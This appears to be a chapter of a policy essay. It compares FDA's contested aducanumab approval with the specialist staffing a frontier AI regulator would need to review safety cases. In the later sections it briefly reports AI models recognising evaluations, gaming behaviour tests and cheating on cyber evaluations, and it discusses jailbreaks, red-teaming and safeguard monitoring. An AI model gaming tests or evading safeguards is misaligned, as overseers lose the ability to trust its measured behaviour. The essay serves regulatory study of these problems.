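Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 its maker, Biogen, began two identical trials, Study 301 and Study 302, in people at an early stage of the disease. Patients received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo every four weeks for about 18 months. The main measure was an 18-point scale of thinking and daily functioning, on which a higher score is worse.

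When about half the patients had had time to finish, an independent committee checked whether the trials were worth continuing. It pooled the data from both trials to project their final results. Under Biogen's rule, the trials were futile if each dose in each trial had less than a 20% chance of showing a significant benefit. The projections met that rule, and Biogen stopped the trials in March 2019.

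Patients had kept attending appointments for almost three months after the cut-off date for that check. When Biogen added the extra data and ran the main analysis it had originally planned, the two trials disagreed:

| | Study 301 | Study 302 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 1,647 | 1,638 |
| Average decline on placebo | 1.56 points | 1.74 points |
| High dose compared with placebo | 0.03 points worse (p = 0.83) | 0.39 points better (p = 0.012) |
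| Low dose compared with placebo | 0.18 points better (p = 0.23) | 0.26 points better (p = 0.09) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug does nothing, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Only the high dose in Study 302 had a significant result, with patients declining 22% less than those on placebo.

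The precision-weighted average of the two high-dose results is a benefit of about 0.17 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a benefit of 0.38 to a harm of 0.04, so the combined result is not statistically significant. If the drug worked equally well in both trials, chance would produce a gap this large between their results about one time in twenty. We can't tell from these figures which trial was misleading.

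The drug also carried a risk of brain swelling and small bleeds. Scans showed one or both in 41% of patients on the highest dose, compared with 10% on placebo, although most of those affected had no symptoms.

### Where the reviewers parted

Kevin Krudys, the clinical reviewer, considered Study 302 exceptionally persuasive because patients on the high dose also did better on several other measures. He thought a smaller, earlier trial, Study 103, supported it. He accepted that Study 301 had failed but looked for possible reasons.

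One possible reason for the different results was the dose. Biogen at first gave a lower maximum dose to patients with a gene variant that makes brain swelling more likely, then raised it partway through. Study 302 ran slightly later, so more of its patients received the full dose. Another possible reason was that nine patients in the high-dose group of Study 301 declined very fast, compared with four or five in every other group. Excluding them changed that group's result from 2% worse than placebo to 6% better, still well below the 22% in Study 302.

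Tristan Massie, the statistical reviewer, held that only the analyses Biogen had planned in advance, which compared the randomized groups, were valid. Patients who manage to stay on a full dose may differ in other ways from those who don't, so comparing them with placebo patients can mislead. He also found evidence against the dose explanation, since patients without the gene variant had been on the full dose schedule from the start but seemed to benefit less than those with it.

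Some of Massie's points were weaker. He suggested that Study 302 looked positive because placebo patients who joined after the dose change had declined unusually fast. Krudys answered that the drug's advantage over placebo was almost the same before the change (0.35 points) as after it (0.38). This answered the objection well but did not explain Study 301.

The pharmacologists simulated how often an ineffective drug would produce the whole pattern of results, and concluded that this was practically impossible. The statisticians replied that the pharmacologists had redefined a false positive after seeing the data and had left out some of the ways one could occur. Massie also argued that once the low dose had failed on the main measure in Study 302, Biogen's plan did not allow the company to count the other measures. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, running two independent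 tests raises the chance of at least one to 9.75% (1 − 0.95²).

The statisticians and pharmacologists also disagreed about whether losing plaque was linked to slower decline. The statisticians compared individual patients and found little or no link between how much plaque a patient lost and how that patient fared. The pharmacologists compared group averages and found that groups that lost more plaque generally declined less. They considered individual comparisons unreliable because Biogen's randomisation had balanced the groups but not the individual patients. The high-dose group in Study 301 did not fit the pharmacologists' pattern, since it lost a lot of plaque but did no better than the placebo group.

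These disagreements were mostly about method. Another meeting was unlikely to settle them, but a new trial might have, and Massie called for one, according to RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*.

### Why the dispute surfaced late

FDA's Equal Voice policy covers such cases. The signing official decides only after every relevant discipline has contributed, and a discipline that cannot accept a pending decision should take the matter up the management chain, if necessary to the director of FDA's drug centre. The policy gives disciplines an equal chance to speak but doesn't give their views equal weight.

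FDA's later review of its own conduct appears in *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), a collection of internal documents published by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce. (Aduhelm was the drug's trade name.) In September 2019, Massie told an internal meeting of statisticians that the evidence was insufficient; the clinical team was not present. A month later, FDA told Biogen that the evidence so far pointed towards full approval.

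From about that time, the clinical team explored the data with Biogen largely without the statisticians, who said the team had told them they were no longer needed. The statisticians also said that in July 2020 Dunn told them to concentrate on Study 302 and said they did not need to review Study 301. But their director thought their job was to judge all the evidence. The two offices had therefore never agreed which should decide whether the evidence as a whole was good enough.

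The Office of Neuroscience said it did not understand how deep the disagreement was until about ten days before papers were due for a public meeting of outside advisers. The director of the Office of New Drugs, one level above Dunn, first heard of it around the deadline. Postponing the meeting would have risked missing FDA's December target for a decision, so it went ahead, and the dispute reached the advisers before it reached the head of the drug centre. Like ONR's procedure for differences of opinion, Equal Voice works only if someone raises the objection in time.

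### The advisory committee

The FDA prepared the committee's main briefing document jointly with Biogen. The agency had used joint documents only nine times before, all for cancer drugs, and its cancer office said it would hesitate to use one when reviewers disagreed. The statisticians received the draft two or three days before their comments were due. Their review appeared as the second appendix, starting on page 246.

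The committee met on 6 November 2020 and voted on four questions:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Study 302, viewed without Study 301, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103 support this? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence of an effect on the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

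The Washington Post reports that one member, the biostatistician Scott Emerson, called FDA's case "terrifically one-sided", and that members were unhappy that Massie gave no presentation. According to FDA's records, he recorded one and members received the recordings beforehand, so they may have wanted to hear from him in person.

By Krudys's own account, the members largely endorsed the draft statistical review. They could do so only because FDA had given them the full draft. A joint summary that played down the disagreement would have given them only the clinical team's account and Biogen's, which were much the same.

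### Approval on a different basis

The FDA then took the application to an internal council of senior experts, which met on 31 March and 7 April 2021. Most members thought the evidence fell short of the standard for ordinary approval, and most recommended another trial. One senior leader suggested accelerated approval, but the minutes record no further discussion of it because nobody had presented it as an option.

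Accelerated approval is for drugs that treat serious diseases. The company has to show that its drug changes a surrogate, which is a measure such as a scan or blood test result that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit.

On 26 April, senior officials discussed this route with Patrizia Cavazzoni, the director of the drug centre. She supported it, as did the heads of clinical pharmacology and medical policy and two leaders from elsewhere in FDA. Sylva Collins, the head of biostatistics, said there was not enough evidence for accelerated approval or any other kind. FDA told Biogen about the new route two days later and approved the drug on 7 June.

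Dunn's memorandum starts by noting that reviewers in all three disciplines that assessed effectiveness agreed that Study 301 had failed and that its failure created uncertainty. Dunn praised the two favourable reviews but did not say that Massie was wrong. He concluded that it was unclear whether the evidence of benefit to patients met the ordinary standard, and argued that accelerated approval exists for this kind of uncertainty.

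He then had to answer two questions. The first was whether aducanumab removed plaque, and all three trials showed clearly that it did. The second was whether removing plaque was reasonably likely to help patients. Dunn gave six reasons to think so:

- amyloid plaque is a defining feature of the disease, and some inherited forms result from mutations that affect amyloid
- groups of patients that lost more plaque generally declined less
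- patients did better in Studies 302 and 103, where the drug also removed plaque
- trials of other amyloid antibodies showed a similar relationship
- other biological markers of the disease improved too
- early follow-up data suggested that patients who had lost the most plaque were more stable

Dunn acknowledged that using a surrogate to rescue a failed trial is usually inappropriate. He thought aducanumab was different because there was also evidence that patients had benefited. But much of that evidence came from Study 302, the trial in dispute, and at least three of his six reasons depended partly on that trial. If Massie was right about Study 302, the case for relying on the surrogate was weaker too.

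FDA's 2018 guidance also cast doubt on the reasons that did not depend on Study 302. It stated that there was not yet sufficiently reliable evidence that an effect on such markers would predict a benefit. FDA later explained that it had relied on newer results from aducanumab and two similar drugs, some of which had appeared after the advisory committee met. New evidence can justify a regulator changing its mind, but it was also a good reason for FDA to consult the committee again.

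Some specialists had considered the new criterion. FDA had listed accelerated approval as an option in June 2019, Krudys's review supported it, and the pharmacologists and statisticians had both analysed the link between plaque and decline. But at the November meeting, Dunn told the outside advisers that FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". On the day of the approval, Dunn acknowledged in a letter to the committee's chair, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (2021), that the members had "not directly discussed" accelerated approval.

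The advisers mostly accepted that the drug affected plaque, but doubted that this was connected with how patients fared. No law required FDA to call them back. However, changing the criterion let FDA approve the drug without formally rejecting their advice, because they had advised on a different question.

The change also helped to justify wider use of the drug. FDA first approved it for Alzheimer's disease in general, although the trials had included only people at an early stage. FDA reasoned in part that the antibody would probably bind to amyloid at later stages too. A month later, after criticism from doctors, it revised the label to recommend starting treatment only in patients like those in the trials.

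### Publication, inquiries and withdrawal

FDA made the disagreement public. By late June it had posted six review files, including the full statistical review and memoranda from Dunn and two of his superiors, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2021). Outsiders could see who had objected, on what grounds and how the managers had answered, which is far more than ONR published about security at Sizewell C. The Hospitalist reports that Cavazzoni wrote that "every opinion was heard". The files support her claim on whether the drug met the ordinary standard of approval, but less so on the surrogate, which FDA had considered seriously for only a few weeks.

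Three members of the advisory committee resigned. One of them called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

After an 18-month investigation, staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between FDA and Biogen in the year before the application (*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, 2022). FDA's internal review had found that this collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" but was appropriate because patients badly needed a treatment and Study 302 looked promising. The congressional staff objected that FDA had agreed to work with Biogen before knowing whether the data supported approval.

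Dunn had thought early on that Study 302 might be "a home run", and his office had spent a year analysing the data with the company. After that, even an official acting in good faith would find it hard to weigh a statistician's objection impartially. FDA could have given the decision to someone outside the collaboration.

The House committees recommended that FDA keep records of its contacts with companies, set rules for joint briefing documents and update its guidance on Alzheimer's drugs. None of these measures would require FDA to consult its advisers again when it changes the basis for an approval. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services announced a separate inquiry into accelerated approval in August 2021. Its first report, in September 2022, covered delays in confirmatory trials.

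The FDA's leaders have since defended the decision by pointing to lecanemab, a similar antibody. In Pink Sheet's *Relitigating Aduhelm*, Cavazzoni says the work on aducanumab led to "a leap in our understanding" of amyloid as a surrogate. Lecanemab slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people in 2022, which makes the surrogate more credible. But another amyloid antibody, Roche's gantenerumab, failed in two trials the same year, and lecanemab's success cannot show that aducanumab works.

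Only the confirmatory trial could have shown that for aducanumab, and FDA had given Biogen until August 2029 to complete it. The drug earned only $3 million in 2021. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited its coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen took the drug off the market in February 2024 for financial reasons and said it would end its trials that May, according to an update to *Aducanumab Setback* (Gutis, 2020). FDA had approved the drug on condition that Biogen resolve the uncertainty later, and Biogen had not done so when it gave up the drug.

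## Specialists a frontier AI regulator would need

The FDA knows that reviewing a drug application requires a statistician and a toxicologist. A frontier AI regulator has no such list of specialists, but it could make one by going through a published safety case and identifying who could judge whether each claim is true.

### An example safety case for an AI assistant

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer. The developer's AI assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm, for instance with a pathogen, so the developer has to show that its safeguards keep the risk low. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this kind of argument a control safety case. The simpler alternative is an inability safety case, in which the developer argues that the model can't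 provide that help.

The case concerns novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. To stop them, the developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, screens requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers, checks users' identities and bans suspicious accounts. It also pays people to report jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, and updates the safeguards every 24 hours.

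A red team hired to attack an AI assistant's safeguards tries to get useful answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer puts the times into an "uplift model", which estimates how much expected harm the assistant adds each year. If the estimate is below a threshold, the developer releases the assistant. The red team keeps attacking after release, and the developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month of learning that the risk is rising towards the threshold.

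The claims call for quite different reviewers:

| Claim | Evidence in the example | Expertise needed to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant adds serious risk by only one route | Experts' reading of capability tests | Threat modelling, capability measurement |
| The test requests resemble what attackers would ask | Expert assessment | Threat modelling |
| The test does not flatter the safeguards | Comparison of the tested and released versions | Safeguards, threat modelling |
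| The red team is at least as able and motivated as real novices | Credentials, large payments for success, no shares in the company | Safeguards, human factors |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Argument that models can't reliably fake good behaviour | Model behaviour, interpretability |
| The developer has not overstated how much time bans cost attackers | A separate red team, expert assessment | Safeguards, threat modelling |
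| The uplift model does not understate the risk | Expert assessment | Statistics, threat modelling |
| If the safeguards suddenly failed, the risk would take over a month to reach the threshold | Simulation, expert assessment | Statistics, threat modelling |
| The developer will act within a month | Written policies | Organisational capability |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Written policies, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them | Security, organisational capability |

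In seven places the evidence is wholly or partly expert judgement, and four of those entries consist only of the words "Expert assessment". That is fair enough in a sketch, but in a real submission a regulator would want to know who the experts were and what they had looked at, and it would need its own people who could question them.

The third claim is a good example of an interface. During the test, the developer updates the safeguards every 24 hours and after every three successful requests, but after release it updates them only every 24 hours. The tested version is therefore stronger, so the test would normally overstate the protection. The developer answers that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. A safeguards engineer can confirm the update schedule, but only someone who knows how a novice would try to make a weapon can judge whether three answers a day is the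 right number. If forty answers in one afternoon would help a novice more than three would, the test overstates the protection.

The last two claims have the least evidence, although the rest of the case depends on them. Restricting access to a popular product would cost the developer revenue, and a written policy doesn't show that its executives would do it. The case also dismisses the risk that outsiders might remove the safeguards, but it doesn't address the risk that an employee might. The organisational capability inspectors at Sizewell C would probably have asked who had the authority to restrict access and whether a parent company could overrule them.

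### How the experts' numbers combine

The uplift model calculates the expected annual harm as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after an attacker has spent time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant. Safeguards reduce R by making attackers take longer to reach the same chance of success.

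Suppose that 50 novices a year make an attempt, that each needs 90 answers, and that they get three a day. Without safeguards this takes 30 days. If 40% of novices persist that long and one in ten of those succeeds, there are 50 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2 successes a year. The red team finds that evading the safeguards adds 60 days. The threat modellers estimate that only 5% of novices would persist for 90 days, so successes fall to 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25 a year. (Assume that nobody would succeed without the assistant.)

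If 20% actually persisted, there would be one success a year, four times the developer's estimate, even though the red team measured the 60 days correctly. Someone who studies how people behave should assess the persistence figure, because a machine learning engineer has no special knowledge of it.

A statistician might also have noticed an apparent slip in the published formulas. The paper calculates the risk with no assistant using the success rate of people who have the assistant without safeguards. Anyone who followed the formula as printed would get a negative uplift whenever the safeguards slowed attackers at all, and would conclude that releasing the assistant reduced risk.

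Clymer and colleagues call the model a toy with very uncertain inputs and the one-month deadline arbitrary. In their simulation, the risk crosses the threshold three months after a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards appears. They acknowledge that some kinds of harm would happen too fast for this argument to work. A biology specialist might therefore accept the one-month deadline and a cyber specialist reject it.

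### The wider list

Misuse by novices is only one of the risks that developers say they manage. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies. The policies it first studied set thresholds for abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, replicating autonomously and automating AI research. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds that a model can do harm before its public release, through misuse by staff, theft or its own actions. Safety cases for these risks would depend much more on how the model behaves unsupervised and how well the company protects it than a safety case for misuse by novices would.

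Together these claims suggest nine specialisms:

| AI specialism | What its specialists would ask | Nearest ONR specialism |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling in biology, chemistry and cyber | Who could do serious harm with this model, by what steps, and what stops them now? | Fault studies |
| Capability measurement and statistics | What can the model do at its best, and how certain is the result? | Probabilistic safety analysis |
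| Training and model behaviour | What has training taught the model to do, and will it do the same in new situations? | Fuel and core |
| Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings | Does the model's internal processing match the reasons it gives? | Structural integrity |
| Safeguards and monitoring | Can people or the model get round the controls, and would anyone notice? | Control and instrumentation |
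| Security of weights and infrastructure | Could someone steal, copy or alter the model? | Protective and cyber security |
| Human factors | Can staff and users do what the case relies on them to do? | Human factors |
| Multi-agent systems | What could many copies do together that one copy would not? | Internal hazards |
| Organisational capability | Will the company keep its promises when they become expensive? | Organisational capability |

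Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's classifiers, identity checks or bans, so a security failure can undo most of the safeguards in the example case at once.

The regulator would need human factors specialists because, in the example case, a person reviews the worst incidents before the developer reports a user to the authorities. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and its classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand, producing 10,000 false alarms a day. If a reviewer can read 100 conversations properly in a shift, the company needs 100 reviewers a day, and each may go months without seeing a real attacker. A human factors specialist would ask how many real cases tired reviewers miss, much as an ONR inspector would ask about an operator who gets one important alarm among thirty.

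Multi-agent systems can have the same problem as the two identical pumps. A developer may use one copy of a model to do a task and another to check it, but the copies had the same training and may have the same blind spots. If the first copy makes a dangerous mistake in one task in 100, and the checker misses one in 100 mistakes of that kind, the developer might multiply these rates and claim one unnoticed mistake in 10,000 tasks. If the checker misses half of the mistakes that the first copy makes, the figure is one in 200.

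### Where the comparison with ONR holds

Organisational capability, security and human factors would transfer from nuclear regulation with the least change. An inspector who found the flaw in Sizewell C's shareholders' agreement could read an AI company's governance documents without knowing much about machine learning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* says that conventional security measures are no less important for frontier AI, although companies must add others for its particular risks. The Forum is an industry body, but it has no obvious reason to mislead on this point.

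Threat modelling plays the same part as fault analysis because it sets the requirements that other specialists test against. But unlike a broken pipe, attackers adapt by sharing jailbreaks and trying new ones, so a threat modeller's estimate can go out of date even if the model and its safeguards don't change.

### Where it fails

ONR's inspectors can compare a pump or a pressure vessel with relevant good practice, but little exists yet for frontier AI. A reviewer who objects to a developer's method therefore usually can't point to an established standard that it breaks. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, published its view of which technical practices developers most urgently need and how it would work with industry to develop them.

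Some of these disciplines also lack an established profession. Statisticians and cyber security specialists can gain the chartered status that ONR looks for in its recruits, but there is no chartered status for interpretability research. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a 2026 advertisement for its Model Transparency team, lists hands-on experience with language models, "good research taste" and the ability to "poke holes in safety claims" among its requirements for research scientists. These are sensible requirements, but each employer has to judge for itself whether a candidate meets them, so a company would have plenty of room to challenge a reviewer's competence in court.

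Models change much faster than reactors, whose safety cases may go ten years between full reviews. Anthropic alone released at least nine models between October 2025 and August 2026. A specialist who spent four months on an assessment might finish after the developer had replaced the model.

The most unusual difference is that a model, unlike a pump, may recognise a test and behave differently. In the example case, the claim that the model behaves normally in tests relies partly on the observation that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour well enough to get through safety testing. That was reasonable in May 2025, but the AI Security Institute has since identified openly available models that game tests of how they tend to behave, and in July 2026 it reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. Cheating on a hacking exercise is different from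 hiding bad intentions, but both make scores less trustworthy, and a specialist who looked only at scores would miss them.

OpenAI made a similar concession when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication. The revision explains that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should consider that absence alongside evidence that the model can recognise evaluations. The list separates interpretability from model behaviour because, if behaviour in tests is unreliable evidence, a regulator needs someone who can look for other kinds of evidence.

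### Who does this work in late 2026

The British institute comes closest to having the specialists on the list. It reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. ONR has roughly four times as many inspectors but less than twice the budget. The institute's advertisements and publications show how it organises its staff:

| Team | Main work | Specialisms covered |
|---|---|---|
| Chem-Bio | Tests what models add to biology and chemistry, and which safeguards work | Threat modelling, capability measurement, safeguards |
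| Cyber and Autonomous Systems | Tests hacking, independent work and AI research | Threat modelling, capability measurement |
| Red Team | Attacks safeguards and companies' internal monitors, tests for misbehaviour | Safeguards, model behaviour |
| Model Transparency | Studies whether tests and monitoring still work | Interpretability, model behaviour |
| Human Influence | Studies persuasion, flattery and whether AI systems say what they are | Human factors, in part |
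| Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations | Will model how AI agents could cause harm | Multi-agent systems, in part |

The AI Security Institute mostly groups people by risk, whereas ONR groups its inspectors by discipline. The institute's August 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, describes a team of machine learning researchers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists and biosecurity experts. This puts the person who knows how long a novice would persist in the same team as the person who tests the model. The drawback is that a statistician in Chem-Bio and one in the cyber team may develop different standards, which ONR's Heads of Profession are there to prevent.

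The AI Security Institute's cyber team has its own specialists in running projects. The job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* makes the successful candidate responsible for resolving dependencies between pieces of work and making sure the research is rigorous enough to inform policy. For the misuse group within the Red Team, the institute's *Misuse Red Team* asks for a record of papers in leading machine learning conferences or journals. Such a record is a better guide to whether someone can invent an attack than to whether they can judge a company's argument.

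The Model Transparency team does the work most like ONR's. Its members may review companies' risk assessments and safety cases, and independently analyse claims about alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) before a company decides whether to release the model.

But the AI Security Institute has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not receive information about how companies train the leading models, according to the New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both may be true if companies discuss their methods without handing over the details, but a specialist in model training would need those details. Even access to the models depends on goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that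 in September the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and that access returned only after 17 days.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has about $10 million in funding for 2026, according to the New York Times. The British institute's £66 million is nearly nine times as much, about $88 million at the newspaper's exchange rate. The two bodies jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so the American centre can draw on the British institute's specialists for at least some work.

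The EU has the legal powers that the British institute lacks. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can alert it to serious risks. The panel is closer to ONR's outside committee on graphite than to ONR's inspectorate, because its members advise the Office, which makes the decisions.

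Outside government, METR measures how well models work autonomously, and Apollo Research tests them for deception. Gray Swan works on attacks against safeguards, and the security company Irregular has studied cyber capabilities with the British institute. These evaluators mostly cover the middle of the list, from capability measurement to safeguards.

None of the research areas the British institute gives as examples covers whether a company can keep its promises, whether its weights are secure or whether its staff would respond properly to an alarm. The institute's Human Influence team studies how AI affects users, not whether a tired reviewer would spot an attacker. The National Cyber Security Centre could help with the security of weights. For organisational capability, the only obvious partners are regulators such as ONR.

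Multi-agent systems are a different kind of gap, because little is known about their risks. When recruiting for its new agentic team, the AI Security Institute said that risk models for AI agents "remain far less developed" than those for cyber security or for chemistry and biology. Hiring more people would therefore not immediately give a regulator an established method to apply.

### The supply of specialists

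On a rough calculation, a regulator might need about 37 specialists, not counting lead inspectors and managers. This assumes that five developers each submit nine models a year, and that each of the nine specialisms needs three weeks to assess a submission and another week for a second specialist to check the result. Each specialism would then have 45 × 4 = 180 weeks of work a year, enough for about four people working 44 weeks each. Small updates would need less work and difficult cases much more.

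Thirty-seven people is a small number compared with the British institute's existing staff. It would be harder to find four people in every specialism who are qualified, independent and willing. Alignment does seem to have a reasonable number of researchers. The institute's Alignment Project, a research fund, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for its first round, and chose 60. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, from the training programme MATS, gives figures of about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort. But most of these people want to do research, and reviewing other people's safety cases is a different job.

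Pay is a problem for the top specialists. Most of the institute's offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The expected salary for the Model Transparency post, £85,000 to £95,000, is close to what ONR pays a specialist in probabilistic safety analysis. But The New York Times reports that many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, an alternative that few graphite inspectors have. Some described their time at the institute as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they plan to leave.

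Vetting further limits who can be hired. The Chem-Bio post requires the government's highest common level of clearance, which normally takes about ten years of residence in the UK. This requirement is reasonable because these specialists may handle secret intelligence about weapons, but many people who understand the newest models have not lived in the UK that long.

### Small teams and contractors

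A regulator could give each safety case to three or four capable generalists instead of separate specialists. They would all read the whole case, so they would be less likely to repeat the FAA's mistake with MCAS, where different groups knew about different versions of the system. Shared tools have made this more practical. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published a playbook of its evaluation methods and software, intended for anyone from a single researcher to an organisation starting from nothing.

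However, tools don't supply the expert judgements in the example case. A generalist can run the red team's software and find that evasion takes 60 days, but deciding whether the 90 requests would help a novice make progress still requires a virologist. Small teams are probably adequate for the lead inspector's job and for inability cases where the model falls far short of a threshold, but they are a weak choice for a model that is dangerous without its safeguards.

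Contractors could fill some of the gaps. ONR already uses them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to help set requirements that the UK Accreditation Service could then use to certify private evaluators. They put the British AI assurance industry at 12,500 jobs, but those jobs cover many kinds of AI, so the number of people who could assess a frontier safety case must be far smaller. The service also could not certify evaluators until there was some agreement on what a competent evaluation looks like.

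Government contractors may not see everything that a state body can. In 2024 the AI Security Institute argued that state evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information in their tests. A private firm could still test safeguards or check statistics, while the regulator kept the parts of threat modelling that depend on such information.

Specialists need to be independent, whoever employs them. In the example case, members of the red team own no shares in the developer, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. Institutional ties are harder to remove. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project's £27 million, and EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity lab. A voluntary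 contribution gives the donor more influence, even if it never uses it, than the nuclear industry gets by funding ONR, because it pays through charges that a licensee cannot withdraw when it dislikes an inspector's conclusion.

### AI systems as reviewers

If human specialists are scarce, a regulator might ask AI systems to review safety cases. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs in which one researcher was confident and saw a clear difference. Other researchers' scores agreed with those choices 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

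Even 60% may overstate the models' ability. On 92 pairs, a reviewer who guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, and if 19 models all guessed independently, the best of them would score about 60% on average. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and by the same amount in a second version of the test, which is some evidence against pure luck. But the other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of chance, so a regulator can't assume that a capable model has this kind of judgement.

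The models made mistakes that would also matter in reviewing safety cases. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question at the top of the page, despite instructions not to focus on this. A reviewer who did the same might approve a safety case because it addressed every heading in the regulator's guidance, and miss a danger the guidance didn't mention. ONR's inspectors guard against this by working out what they expect before they read much of a submission.

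The human results also call for caution. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance, so the 77% applies to the pairs that were easiest to agree on. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 reasoned only briefly and could not search the web. The timetable supports the first point, with 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for 15 proposals. Both people and models might do better with the weeks a specialist inspector gets. Judging which research is worth doing is also more subjective than checking whether evidence supports a claim.

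Other work supports this conclusion, though. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared automated evaluators with 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas. No model had a correlation with the experts above 0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in the ratings. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), two AI judges decided whether answers from small language models were safe. Their agreement was 0.75 on one set of tests and 0.81 on another, but they were inconsistent enough on ambiguous answers to change the ranking of the models, and ambiguous cases are where a regulator most needs its specialists.

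AI systems are more useful where someone can check the answer. Baig and colleagues point out that most efforts to automate research concentrate on fields with clear measures of success, such as mathematics and software. A safety case involves plenty of such checkable work. A model could recalculate the uplift estimate with different assumptions, list every claim that rests on "expert assessment" alone, or compare hundreds of documents for conflicting descriptions of the same safeguard. A model might well have spotted the wrong success rate in the published formula. The British institute already offers Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an AI agent's work and decide which parts to examine closely. The evaluators still make the judgement themselves.

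A regulator would also have to choose whose model to use. If it reviewed Anthropic's safety case with an Anthropic model, that model might share the weaknesses of the system under review. A model from another company would reduce that risk, but it would come from a competitor, and the regulator would have to send it Anthropic's confidential evidence.

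## Combining specialist findings on a frontier AI system

Once specialists have assessed a developer's safety case, a frontier AI regulator has to turn their separate conclusions into one decision. It could let any specialist block the release, have a lead assessor decide and give reasons, combine the specialists' confidence numerically, or hold a vote. The choice of method matters most when one specialist disagrees with the rest, or when the case depends on a question outside all of their disciplines.

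| Rule | One specialist objects | Nobody owns a question |
|---|---|---|
| Any specialist can block | The release stops | Nobody objects, so the release goes ahead |
| Lead assessor decides with reasons | The lead has to answer the objection but may overrule it | The lead can assign the question, after noticing it |
| Combine confidence numerically | The total falls, but the result doesn't say why | The calculation treats the answer as certain |
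| Panel vote | The majority outvotes the objector | Any member may raise it, but nobody has to |

### Vetoes and votes

Giving each specialist a veto suits a safety case in which every part is essential. For example, a security specialist who finds that thieves could copy a model's weights shouldn't have to persuade eight colleagues from other fields. ONR's red rating is close to such a veto.

When any one specialist can block a system, mistaken objections add up. If each specialist independently objects to one safe system in 20, four specialists will block a safe system 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴), and nine will block one 37% of the time. The specialist who objects doesn't bear the consequences of the delay, which was one of the Taskforce's complaints about nuclear inspectors.

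A vote has the opposite fault, because it can override the only specialist who has examined a problem. In a panel of nine, the security specialist may be the only person who has examined how the company protects its weights. If that specialist objects but the other eight have found nothing wrong in their own areas, the release passes by eight to one. A count of disciplines would also have settled the FDA's dispute over aducanumab in the drug's favour. Discussion before the vote would help, mainly because it might persuade the other eight to defer to the security specialist.

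### The discursive dilemma

Votes can also produce contradictions. Suppose a release is safe enough only if the safeguards stop attackers and nobody can steal the weights. Three reviewers disagree:

| | Do the safeguards work? | Are the weights secure? | Is the release safe enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

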